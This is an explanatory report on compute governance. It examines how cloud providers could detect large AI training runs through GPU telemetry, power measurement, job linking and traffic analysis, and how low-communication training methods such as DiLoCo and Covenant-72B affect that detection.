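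*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved how to classify jobs reliably without invading customers' privacy, and how to do so when customers try to deceive the classifier. In April 2026, Ansari still rated classification as ready only for cooperative customers, because nobody had systematically tested it against evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

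### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Once a second, they recorded nine signals: how busy the chip was, how busy its memory was, how much memory the job used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data entered and left the chip. Reading these signals does not noticeably slow the job and reveals nothing directly about the customer's code, data or model.

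Training accounted for 867 of the runs, including 421 that the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each one, such as average power, how much the power varied and whether a pattern repeated. They used these to build a random forest, a classifier made up of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a window using a series of yes-or-no questions about its statistics, and the forest combines the results from all 400 trees. The researchers divided the runs into five groups, built the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. They kept all windows from a run in the same group, so the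 classifier could not score well by memorising a run.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the windows of other work as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier built on data from eight chip models and tested on the ninth was more than 99% accurate every time. A classifier built on data from a single consumer chip did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips. A provider or regulator would therefore need recordings from a variety of chips, but might not have to rebuild the classifier for each new chip.

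The false-positive rate is per window, not per customer. An hour contains 120 half-minute windows, so at the average rate a job that isn't training would produce three or four false alarms an hour on a single chip. A provider could wait until many windows on many chips agreed before acting. This would remove scattered errors, but not systematic ones. If a customer's inference service looks like training, it will probably keep looking like training. And since almost no customers are training a frontier model, even a low rate of such mistakes could produce more false suspects than real ones.

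The classifier estimates the probability that each window is training, so its users can decide how much certainty to require. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator searching for covert training might accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs. A cloud provider would probably prefer the opposite, to avoid troubling legitimate customers.

### Results against disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to evade the current classifier, then rebuilt it with the disguised runs included. This produced 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had examples of a family, it detected every further case of that family in their tests.

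A real developer might invent a disguise that the provider has never seen. To test for this, the researchers left out one family of disguises at a time, built the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing family. Detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, with a low of 59%. For the other two, designed in a final round in which the evader could examine the classifier's inner workings, detection fell to 87% and 43%. On machines with several chips working together, the classifier detected every unseen family at least 99.6% of the time.

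The multi-chip result matters most for large training runs, which cannot fit on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it to the distinctive traffic that training creates between chips. But none of their nine signals measures the direct links between the chips in a server, so if they are right, the classifier must have detected that traffic partly through its effects on other readings. A provider that also measured those links might do better.

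The 43% figure comes from an extreme case in which the evader knows exactly how the classifier works. A provider could make this less likely by keeping its classifier secret and updating it often. But the averages cover only disguises that two researchers tried, and a developer with a large budget and a strong reason to hide might find better ones.

Disguises also slow training. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp devised and tested slowed it by between 28% and 69%, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326 days on the same chips. Masking a run would therefore make it look larger in the billing records. A provider that could not tell what the job was would still see a customer using an exceptional number of chip-hours, and could ask for an explanation.

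### What the experiment did not cover

The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's study had eight chips, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. The whole study used about 117 chip-hours. A run that just reaches 10^26 FLOP in the worked example uses nearly 600,000 times as many. They expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because of the communication it requires. This seems plausible, but the connections between servers differ from those inside a server, and nobody has run the classifier on a multi-server cluster.

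The study also assumed that the telemetry was genuine, which a provider can't be sure of when it rents out bare-metal servers. It tested only Nvidia chips. Some large developers train on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which would need similar tests.

The innocent jobs were simpler than those in a commercial data centre. Rahman and Tajdari say they left out large data-processing jobs and inference services with many simultaneous users. Such services are among the main non-training jobs that large customers run, so the false-positive rate in a real cloud could be higher or lower than 3.06%.

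Ansari warns that training is becoming harder to tell apart from inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model spends much of its time producing answers, which is inference, and then learns from the rewards those answers receive. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but Rahman and Tajdari do not mention it among their training runs. Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to calculate, because the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens leaves out the operations used to produce the answers.

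### Measuring from outside the machine

A customer that controls the machine's software could forge the nine signals or replay readings from an innocent job. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signs of activity that would still be useful in that case. These signs are based on how quickly a chip completes computations and how it uses its memory, and do not depend on the manufacturer's counters.

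An instrument outside the machine avoids the problem more directly. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version by plugging one of their computers into a household power meter. The parts of the computer other than the AI chip drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, and 180 to 230 watts during several kinds of disguised training. The chip's own telemetry could not show this increase.

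Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. It did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, so a simpler instrument might be enough. When training was disguised in ways the classifier had not seen before, it detected the training at least 99% of the time in three of four cases, but only 48% to 88% of the time in the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the power dip during an update raised that rate to at least 98%.

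A provider using this method would need a probe on every chip, or at least on a sample. One meter for a whole building would be cheaper, but its readings would mix many jobs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this option with simulated data. Their detector follows the one-second rhythm of training even as it speeds up or slows down. With at least two meter readings a second, it found 96% or more of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

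Only one of the eight disguises tested did much to hide training from the detector, concealing it in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs using that disguise, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per run. Small-scale training with the disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the detector on a real multi-chip facility. Their simulation assumed that one job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. That could be true of a data centre leased to a single developer, but not of one that many customers share. In a shared building, the provider would need a separate meter for each large customer's equipment. The detector responds to any load with a rhythm similar to that of training, so it could mistake other repetitive work for training.

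A provider could also check whether a job matches what the customer declared. Heim and colleagues proposed collecting such declarations from large customers in 2024. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check them with a probe on one H200 GPU. He recorded the chip's supply current when it was idle, when it was reading prompts and when it was generating answers, then built a monitor that flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

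This approach makes evasion harder because the hidden work has to resemble one particular declared job. But Kimpson's test used a single small model with 168 million parameters, and the check depends on the quality of the recordings. If the recordings leave out part of the declared work, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, which at least reveal the mistake. If the recordings include training, however, the monitor can miss later training without any warning. A cloud provider would also have to make new recordings whenever a customer changed its software enough to alter the pattern, which could happen often with a busy developer.

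### From a yes-or-no answer to a total

All these classifiers indicate whether training is taking place at a given moment. To estimate how much training a customer has done, the provider must add up the chip-hours that the classifier labels as training and apply the accounting formula. If the classifier labelled 70% of the chip-hours in the 29,000-chip lease as training, the estimate would be 7 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, and the maximum would be 1.75 × 10^26 at 100% utilisation. A 3% error in the labels would affect this estimate much less than the uncertainty about utilisation.

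Even a perfect classifier and a perfect count would not show whether that total belongs to one model or several. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for practical use ignores absolute levels of power and memory use when it separates training from inference, to avoid overfitting to particular models and chips. A provider would want to keep those readings, because they might help it find out whether two jobs had trained the same model.

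## Can one provider link separate jobs to a single training run?

A cloud provider can often tell that two jobs belong to the same customer, or that data passed between them, but proving that both jobs trained the same model would be much harder. Seferis and Fist, who make the main argument that detection is feasible, largely avoid this problem. Their method finds customers with enough computing power to train a very large model and leaves an inspector to determine how those customers used it.

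### Signs that two jobs belong together

Within one provider, five signs could connect a pair of jobs:

| Sign | What it shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts share a payment method or an administrator | One organisation probably controls both | Two teams in one company, or a reseller paying for its clients |
| The jobs request identical hardware | Both suit the same kind of machine | Most customers choose standard configurations |
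| One job starts as another ends | The second may continue the first | A restart after a failure, or a customer waiting for free chips |
| A large model file passes from one job to the other | The second job had access to the first job's model | The customer is testing the model or offering it to users |
| Simultaneous jobs exchange data at regular intervals | The machines are working on a common task | A large inference service or a scientific simulation |

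Shared payment details and administrators can show that accounts are connected, but not that their jobs train the same model. A recent case outside cloud computing gives some idea of how well such evidence links accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models to train their own. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection harder to see, but Anthropic says it traced them by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

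Anthropic could also read the requests, and part of its evidence was that hundreds of accounts kept sending variations of the same prompt. A cloud provider normally can't see its customers' work, so it would have less evidence. But it would have far fewer accounts to compare, because few customers rent thousands of chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes making providers responsible for noticing when one organisation poses as several customers, and suggests they probably already do this to enforce their terms of service.

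Matching hardware is weak evidence that jobs belong to the same training run. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a training service at Alibaba Cloud with more than 40,000 AI chips. Customers there rent containers, which are isolated software packages that share physical servers, and 83.1% of the containers had eight network cards, usually one for each chip. For small jobs, starting in quick succession is also weak evidence, because more than half of the containers lasted less than an hour and customers started about 2,000 new ones every minute at busy times.

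Both signs mean more when the jobs are very large. If a job on 10,000 chips ended at noon and another of the same size began an hour later, the provider would have good reason to ask whether they were related. The most likely explanation might still be a breakdown. CoreWeave's *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale* cites Meta research that puts the average time between failures at 7.9 hours for a cluster of 1,024 chips and 1.8 hours for one of 16,384. At one failure every 1.8 hours, a 100-day run would break down more than 1,300 times. The provider would be right to add up the jobs before and after each restart, since they trained one model, but the restarts wouldn't mean the customer was hiding anything.

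### Model files

A model file would be the most direct evidence of sequential splitting. To continue the training, the second job has to load the parameters the first job produced. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and the other information developers usually save to resume training can make the file several times larger. If the customer keeps the file in the provider's storage, the provider's records could show that one job wrote it and the next read it, even if the contents were encrypted.

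The transfer doesn't show what the second job did with the model. *FlowMesh* (2025), a paper on scheduling language-model jobs, describes modern development as a series of stages that follow the main training run. Several users may also fine-tune or serve the same base model at once. All these jobs load a large model file, and two unrelated users who download the same openly available model will have files of exactly the same size.

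A second job as large as the first would suggest that training had continued, because testing a model takes far less computation than training it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are harder to distinguish from continued pre-training, but the provider may not need to, since California counts all three toward its compute threshold if the same developer did the work.

### Traffic between jobs

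The best evidence that jobs running at the same time belong to one training run is the traffic between them. Cloud companies already analyse this traffic to find faults. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built for a large training platform. The platform's operators know which machines each customer rents, but not how the customer divides them among jobs.

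The system infers this from network records that list the source, destination, time and size of each transfer. It puts chips that have exchanged data in the same group. Because switches miss traffic inside a server, one job can at first look like several groups, so the system merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the teams using the cluster helped confirm the result. It could also reconstruct when each training step began and ended, with an error below 0.3%.

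Liu and colleagues use a related method at Alibaba Cloud. Their system looks for bursts of traffic that recur with each round of training, typically about every 30 seconds, and infers from them which network connections a job depends on. It needs no information about the model. They ran it on about 2,000 simultaneous training tasks.

These systems show that a provider can map the machines in a job from the outside, quickly and with little overhead. But their designers built them to help customers whose training had slowed or failed, and did not test them on customers who were hiding a connection between jobs. Jiang and colleagues assume that chips exchange data only with others in the same job. If a developer ran two halves of a training run as separate jobs, their system would link the two only if it had records of the network that carried updates between them.

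Records of a provider's fast network between servers may not show that two jobs are connected. *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* explains that AWS's fast network can't carry traffic between data-centre zones or between separate private networks, though ordinary internet-style traffic can cross those boundaries. If two jobs ran in separate private networks, AWS would have to look for the link in its records of ordinary traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests watching how much data a group of chips exchanges with the outside and which internet addresses it contacts, but warns that customers could probably disguise these patterns.

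Heavy, regular traffic does not prove training either, because AWS sells the same fast connection for scientific simulations and for inference services that spread one model over several servers.

### The five assumptions

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms, one for single jobs and one for combinations of jobs. The algorithms use the customer's identity, the timing of the jobs and the traffic between simultaneous jobs, but do not track model files. They rest on five assumptions:

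1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs, because the equipment is so expensive.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without inspecting the customer's code or data.
3. Know-your-customer checks tell a provider which customer is behind each job.
4. Providers can report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, and usually take around 100 days.

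The second assumption is fairly safe, because the algorithms mostly need billing records and network measurements, which a provider has even when the customer runs its own operating system. The first and fourth matter mainly when a developer uses several providers. For a single provider, the argument depends on the provider knowing who its customers are and on developers being in a hurry.

Seferis and Fist aim to make training a large model unnoticed slow, rather than impossible. They would call the method "effectively safe" if a developer could escape detection only by spreading the training over three years or more, because other developers would have moved far ahead by then and regulators would have had time to react. This is a reasonable aim for a policy concerned with the most advanced models, but it is looser than the law, which would require the same reports whether a developer took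 four months or four years to reach 10^26 operations.

### The first algorithm

The first algorithm sorts individual jobs:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for.
2. If the customer says it is training, the provider labels it "training" and stops there.
3. Otherwise, the provider works out how many operations the job could perform, how many it could perform per second, and how much data its servers can exchange per second (the bandwidth).
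4. If all three figures reach their limits, the provider labels the job "training". If only one or two do, it labels the job "potentially training". If none does, it labels the job "non-training".

This algorithm sorts jobs by size, unlike the classifiers that look for signs of training in telemetry. A weather forecast and a training run that used the same machines for the same length of time would have identical figures for compute and speed.

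Seferis and Fist deliberately keep the middle label broad because they would rather mark too many jobs as potential training than miss one, especially if future models turn out to be dangerous. The provider accepts a customer's statement that a job is training, but takes the measurements if the customer says it is something else.

### The second algorithm

The second algorithm examines all of one customer's jobs, including those it has booked but not yet started:

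1. The provider finds the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest.
2. For every possible stretch of time between those two dates, it picks out the jobs that the first algorithm marked as potential training. Presumably this includes the jobs marked as definite training.
3. It takes the jobs that ran one after another, adds up their operations and divides the total by their combined running time to get a speed. If either the total or the speed reaches its limit, it marks the customer for inspection.
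4. It takes the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, adds up their operations and applies the same two tests.
5. It does the same for combinations of sequential and simultaneous jobs.

A customer who stays below the limits in every combination counts as benign.

### What the limits mean in practice

The limit on combined operations is the legal threshold. If that threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for single jobs. They set it this low because many jobs could add up to one large run, and the second algorithm can add up only jobs that the first has marked.

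They choose the speed limit so that a customer who never exceeds it would need three to four years to reach the legal threshold. Taking 3.5 years, which is about 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, gives:

speed limit = 10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 operations per second

The table converts these limits into numbers of chips, assuming each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The European column scales the same limits down to the EU's lower threshold, a calculation Seferis and Fist do not make.

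| Limit | For a threshold of 10^26 | For a threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a single job | 10^24, or 1,000 chips for 12 days | 10^23, or 1,000 chips for 28 hours |
| Combined operations | 10^26, or 10,000 chips for 116 days | 10^25, or 10,000 chips for 12 days |
| Speed | 9 × 10^17 per second, or about 900 chips | 9 × 10^16 per second, or about 90 chips |

All these figures assume that chips run at peak speed. Seferis and Fist use a "theoretical" count of operations but don't say whether the provider should allow for the time chips spend waiting. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, and the speed limit would correspond to about 2,300 chips. A provider would have to decide whether to allow for waiting time before using the method, because the choice changes which customers qualify.

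The limit on bandwidth should match the fastest current connections between AI chips. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on data exchanged between simultaneous jobs by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, trained with one million updates, gives 2 × 10^18 bytes. A thousandth of that is 2 petabytes, or about 230 megabytes per second for 100 days. A provider that meters its network could easily detect that much traffic, but Seferis and Fist concede that the test would fail if the jobs could train with almost no communication.

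The limits would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If legislators lowered the threshold to keep pace, the speed limit would fall from about 900 of today's chips to 300 after one year and 100 after two.

### The three-part run as a test case

Suppose the developer in the earlier example runs all three jobs with one provider, under one name. Each job uses 10,000 chips for 116 days, and the developer claims the first is a weather simulation.

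The first job's chips can perform 10^19 operations per second at peak, 11 times the speed limit. At that speed, the job would pass 10^24 operations in a little over a day. A job of this kind would also normally use the fastest connections available. The first algorithm would therefore label it "training" despite the false description. The second would mark the developer for inspection based on speed alone, either during the first job or when the developer booked it. The provider would not have to wait for the other two jobs or connect them to the first.

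However, an honest customer would get the same result at the same moment if it used the same chips to train three unrelated models or to answer its users' questions.

### Adding up sequential jobs

This is because, in the sequential test, the combined speed of jobs run one after another is the average of their individual speeds, weighted by how long each job lasts. That average cannot be higher than the highest individual speed, so a series of jobs can exceed the speed limit only if at least one job exceeds it alone.

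The test on combined operations adds little more. Seferis and Fist set the speed limit so that a customer who keeps every job in the series below it needs at least 3.5 years to reach 10^26 operations. On their assumptions, detection matters much less by then. Within the period they care about, the sequential test flags the same customers as a simple rule of inspecting anyone who rents more than about 900 chips at once.

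This supports their claim that the method works against sequential splitting. Cutting a run into consecutive parts, however many, does not reduce the number of chips it needs at any one time. But the method finds customers with enough capacity to train a large model. It adds up a customer's jobs without checking whether a model passed from one to the next, so it does not show that the jobs were parts of a single run.

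Adding jobs together is more useful when they run in parallel. Three simultaneous jobs on 400 chips each would fall below the speed limit separately, but together they use 1,200 chips and exceed it. For parallel jobs, the algorithm also requires some evidence of a connection, because it combines only those that have exchanged a large amount of data. However, a large inference service could also produce this evidence by moving data between its parts.

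### Accounts that nobody has connected

The second algorithm starts from a list of one customer's jobs, so someone must first work out which accounts belong to that customer. Seferis and Fist leave this to know-your-customer checks. They don't explain how a provider should find accounts opened under false names, or what happens if it misses some.

If a customer splits training across parallel accounts, failing to link those accounts could defeat the method. Under the speed limit, a customer needs at least 3.5 years to reach the threshold, but only if the provider counts all of that customer's chips. If the provider mistook ten accounts with the same owner for ten separate customers, the owner could reach the threshold in about four months. Even if the accounts exchanged enormous amounts of data, the algorithm as written would not link them, because it compares jobs only within one customer's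 list.

A provider could fix this by first grouping machines by the traffic between them, regardless of whose accounts they are on, and only then adding up each group's compute. The Huawei system already groups machines by traffic. The provider would have to include ordinary network traffic as well as the fast connections. Nobody seems to have tried this on jobs whose owner was trying to make them look separate.

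Sequential splitting is less of a problem at this stage. For the run to finish within 3.5 years, the account in use at any given time must control more than 900 chips, so the provider would flag it even without knowing about the others. The difficulty would come later, when an inspector looked at one account. In the example, the inspector would find 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold, and would need a reason to look for the rest. A shared payment method or a model file from another account could be that reason.

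### How well the argument holds up

Seferis and Fist published the paper in March 2026, in the proceedings of a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They argue that the first algorithm recognises potential training, that the second catches sequential splitting, and that the second also catches parallel splitting unless the parts can train almost independently. They support these claims only by reasoning, and did not run the algorithms on a provider's records or on simulated data.

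The first algorithm would certainly mark a lot of other work, because a job only has to exceed one limit and some of the limits are easy to exceed. AWS offers its fast connection at no extra charge on its recent AI servers, so even a modest job on several of them might reach the bandwidth limit. This does little harm by itself, because the second algorithm ignores small jobs unless they add up to something large. The speed limit matters more, because an inference service on 1,000 chips would exceed it from the start and both algorithms would flag the company that ran it.

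Seferis and Fist reply that a false alarm does little harm because it leads to an inspection, not a penalty. They expect few inspections because only a handful of companies can pay for frontier training. But a company can reach the speed limit long before it can afford a frontier model. For one of their tests, Jiang and colleagues used five training jobs on 1,024 chips, all run by internal users of a single platform. The number of inspections would depend on how many customers rent clusters of that size, not on how many train frontier models.

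They also reply that a developer can mask a training job by adding false activity but can't remove the computation that training requires, so if the real work exceeds a limit, it will still exceed it under any disguise. This argument is convincing for the total number of operations. It also fits the small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, in which the most effective disguise increased the compute that training needed.

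The reply is weaker for speed and bandwidth. A developer can train more slowly, although the assumed deadline limits how slowly. It may also be able to use a training method that needs less communication. Neither change would help much on its own, because the first algorithm marks any job that exceeds even one of the three limits.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. That seems too strong, because the algorithms as written would flag a large cluster whatever it appeared to be doing. A reliable classifier would be valuable for deciding which flagged customers to investigate. Without one, the provider would have no quick way to rule out a large inference service or a scientific simulation.

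### What an inspector could check

Seferis and Fist say little about the inspection, although their method relies on it to answer the hardest question. In the example, that question is whether the second job started from the first job's model. The provider's storage records might show that a large file passed between the jobs. The developer's training logs would be better evidence, because they record the model's prediction error during training. A new model starts with random parameters, so its error is high at first and then falls quickly. A job that continues earlier training starts with an error close to the previous job's final error.

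An inspector would need the developer's cooperation or legal authority to see those logs, and a dishonest developer could alter them. Chip-based attestation might one day make the logs harder to fake. For now, the inspector could compare them with the provider's own records, which the developer cannot change. If the logs described a new model but the provider's records showed that the job began by loading several terabytes from another account, the developer would have to explain why.

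An inspection could also uncover accounts that the provider had not linked to the training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says that, under an international agreement to halt AI development, inspectors at one site might find evidence that leads them to the operation's other sites, even if the operators had disguised their network traffic. At a cloud provider, that evidence could include login details for another account or the address of a server that received updates.

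## Does training that needs little communication remove the evidence?

Low-communication training removes much of the evidence that connects simultaneous jobs, but not the evidence that each job is training. In the largest public run of this kind as of March 2026, each participant sent roughly 2,000 times less data than conventional training would have required. Each still sent about 10 terabytes, which a cloud provider could easily measure but might struggle to distinguish from ordinary traffic. The run used only about a twentieth of the European compute threshold, so applying its results to frontier training requires some extrapolation.

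### Why copies of a model exchange updates

In conventional training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups synchronise their copies at every step. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the parameters, from its own share of the data. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change. Without this averaging, the copies would become different models.

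A gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each group has to send 200 gigabytes at every step. Links between distant data centres are usually too slow for this.

Low-communication training lets each group take many steps on its own before the groups exchange anything. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the version on which most later work builds. At each exchange, the groups calculate:

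Δ = average of (θ_old − θ_new)

Here θ_old is the set of parameters all the groups shared after the last exchange, and θ_new is the set one group has reached since. The groups treat Δ as a gradient and use it to update the shared model. They also carry over part of the previous update, which works much better than simply averaging the copies.

Δ is as large as an ordinary gradient, so the saving comes from sending it less often. With eight groups, Douillard and colleagues communicated 500 times less than in conventional training and trained an equally good model on C4, a collection of web text.

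This saving applies only between groups. The chips inside each group still exchange data at every step, so the power and traffic patterns that identify training remain.

### From bursts to a continuous flow

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but not the peak bandwidth, because each group sends its whole update at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them in turn while the chips keep computing, which makes slower connections usable.

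*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removed the need for groups to wait for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends the result back. The Google researchers mainly wanted training to continue when chips fail. They used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps.

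They compared low-communication training across eight groups with conventional training, using models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Average scores on text tests differed by less than one percentage point in either direction. On image tests, the low-communication models scored between 0.8 and 2.1 points lower at all three sizes, although the gap reversed when the researchers trained the smallest model on 50 times as much data. They also cite Acker and colleagues, who found in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than conventional training.

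Compression can reduce the traffic further. When the Google researchers cut each number in an update from 16 bits to 4, the model's prediction error rose by 0.09%, but with 2 bits it rose by 32%.

Google researchers also trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight groups of chips across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's summary of the work, says the groups were in four regions and used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as with all the groups in one data centre. Conventional training over the same distances was more than 20 times slower, but the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived because they had not reserved extra network capacity for it. Google also reports that the required bandwidth across eight data centres fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second, but this result comes from a simulation of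 a 5-billion-parameter model and includes 4-bit compression.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that chips spend less time waiting with a newer variant of DiLoCo than with the original, but it tested only models with up to about one billion parameters.

### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that anyone with suitable chips could join. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds.

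The run used a compression method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, rounded the 64 largest in each block to 2 bits and sent only those. It recorded what it had left out and added most of that to its next update. This correction may explain why 2-bit numbers worked here when they did so much damage in Google's test.

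An update came to about 2 gigabytes, including the position of each number. This is a 73-fold reduction from 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Lidin and colleagues report a reduction of more than 146-fold because they compare the 2 gigabytes with updates at four bytes per parameter.

Covenant-72B's developers also compared it with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained conventionally. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25%. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens.

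| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Groups | Exchanges between groups | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 | Every 100 steps, compressed | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | – | Every step, compressed | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 | Every 30 steps, compressed | 67.1% |
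| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | One cluster | Conventional | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | One cluster | Conventional | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both conventional models on some other tests, including HellaSwag, which measures common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models used different data and training recipes. It therefore can't show whether, or by how much, the reduced communication lowered quality. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind current frontier models.

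### A traffic calculation

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters for 100,000 steps over 100 days, using several groups of chips. Conventional training would send 20 petabytes between the groups. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold for flagging traffic between jobs a few orders of magnitude lower. A threshold 1,000 times lower would be 20 terabytes.

| Method | Sent per exchange | Sent over the whole run | Average rate | Compared with the alarm |
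|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 200 GB | 20 PB | 2.3 GB per second | 1,000 times above |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 200 GB | 200 TB | 23 MB per second | 10 times above |
| Exchange every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | 2 GB | 2 TB | 0.23 MB per second | 10 times below |

The last row combines savings that cut traffic 10,000-fold, which no large run has yet matched. Covenant-72B cut it about 2,200-fold. With Covenant-72B's settings, each group in the example would send about 9 terabytes, still too little to set off the alarm. With 4-bit compression and Google's schedule, each group would send about 200 terabytes, enough to set it off.

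However, these figures count only what one group sends. Covenant-72B's participants also downloaded each other's updates, so the settings imply that a participant who stayed for the whole run sent about 10 terabytes and received about 170 over roughly 80 days. An alarm that counted a job's traffic in both directions would easily have detected this. Incoming traffic can be smaller in other designs. In Google's system, for example, each group receives one merged update instead of a separate update from every other group.

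The Covenant-72B totals are estimates, and they are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. At 500 megabits per second, downloading a round's updates from 19 other participants would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. Either the connections were faster or the participants moved less data than the published settings imply.

A provider could lower the alarm threshold to 1 terabyte to catch the case in the last row of the table, but this would also flag more innocent customers. For example, copying a 100-billion-parameter model to a backup site five times moves 1 terabyte. Loading 20 trillion tokens of training text from another site, at about four bytes per token, moves 80 terabytes.

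The right limit therefore depends on how many ordinary customers move this much data. A provider could count them in its own network records before setting the alarm. It would need to count only simultaneous jobs it had already marked as possible training.

### Would the remaining traffic stand out?

Seferis and Fist expect the evidence to remain. They argue that even if communication were cut 1,000-fold or more, a frontier training run would still exchange a large amount of data at regular intervals. They add that a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so a provider could treat any job that does as suspicious.

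A provider can easily measure 2 terabytes of traffic, but the amount alone is weak evidence if backups and other data transfers are just as large. Many training jobs also communicate with the outside to load data or save copies of the model, though most of those transfers go mainly in one direction. Jobs that train one model together have to send and receive updates throughout the run, so a provider could look for that two-way traffic among jobs it had already classified as training.

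The timing of the traffic may be less useful for detection than it used to be. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates in a burst about every 21 minutes. Seferis and Fist expect this kind of regular pattern, but they did not test that expectation on recorded traffic. The streaming and decoupled versions spread the same exchange over a steady flow of fragments. That flow is still tied to the training steps, but a detector looking for isolated bursts might miss it.

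Seferis and Fist concede that training with almost no exchange of data would still defeat their method. One way to do this, suggested in a 2024 study by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, is to train a model's specialised parts, called experts, separately and combine them at the end. A provider would then see no regular exchange, although someone would still have to bring the finished parts together. Seferis and Fist point out that the study was much smaller than a frontier training run.

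Their last argument is that each part of a frontier run would itself be a very large job. This is persuasive if the developer uses only a few groups, because a provider would inspect jobs of that size anyway. They concede that detection would be harder if a developer could use many small groups instead.

### What small runs can tell us about large ones

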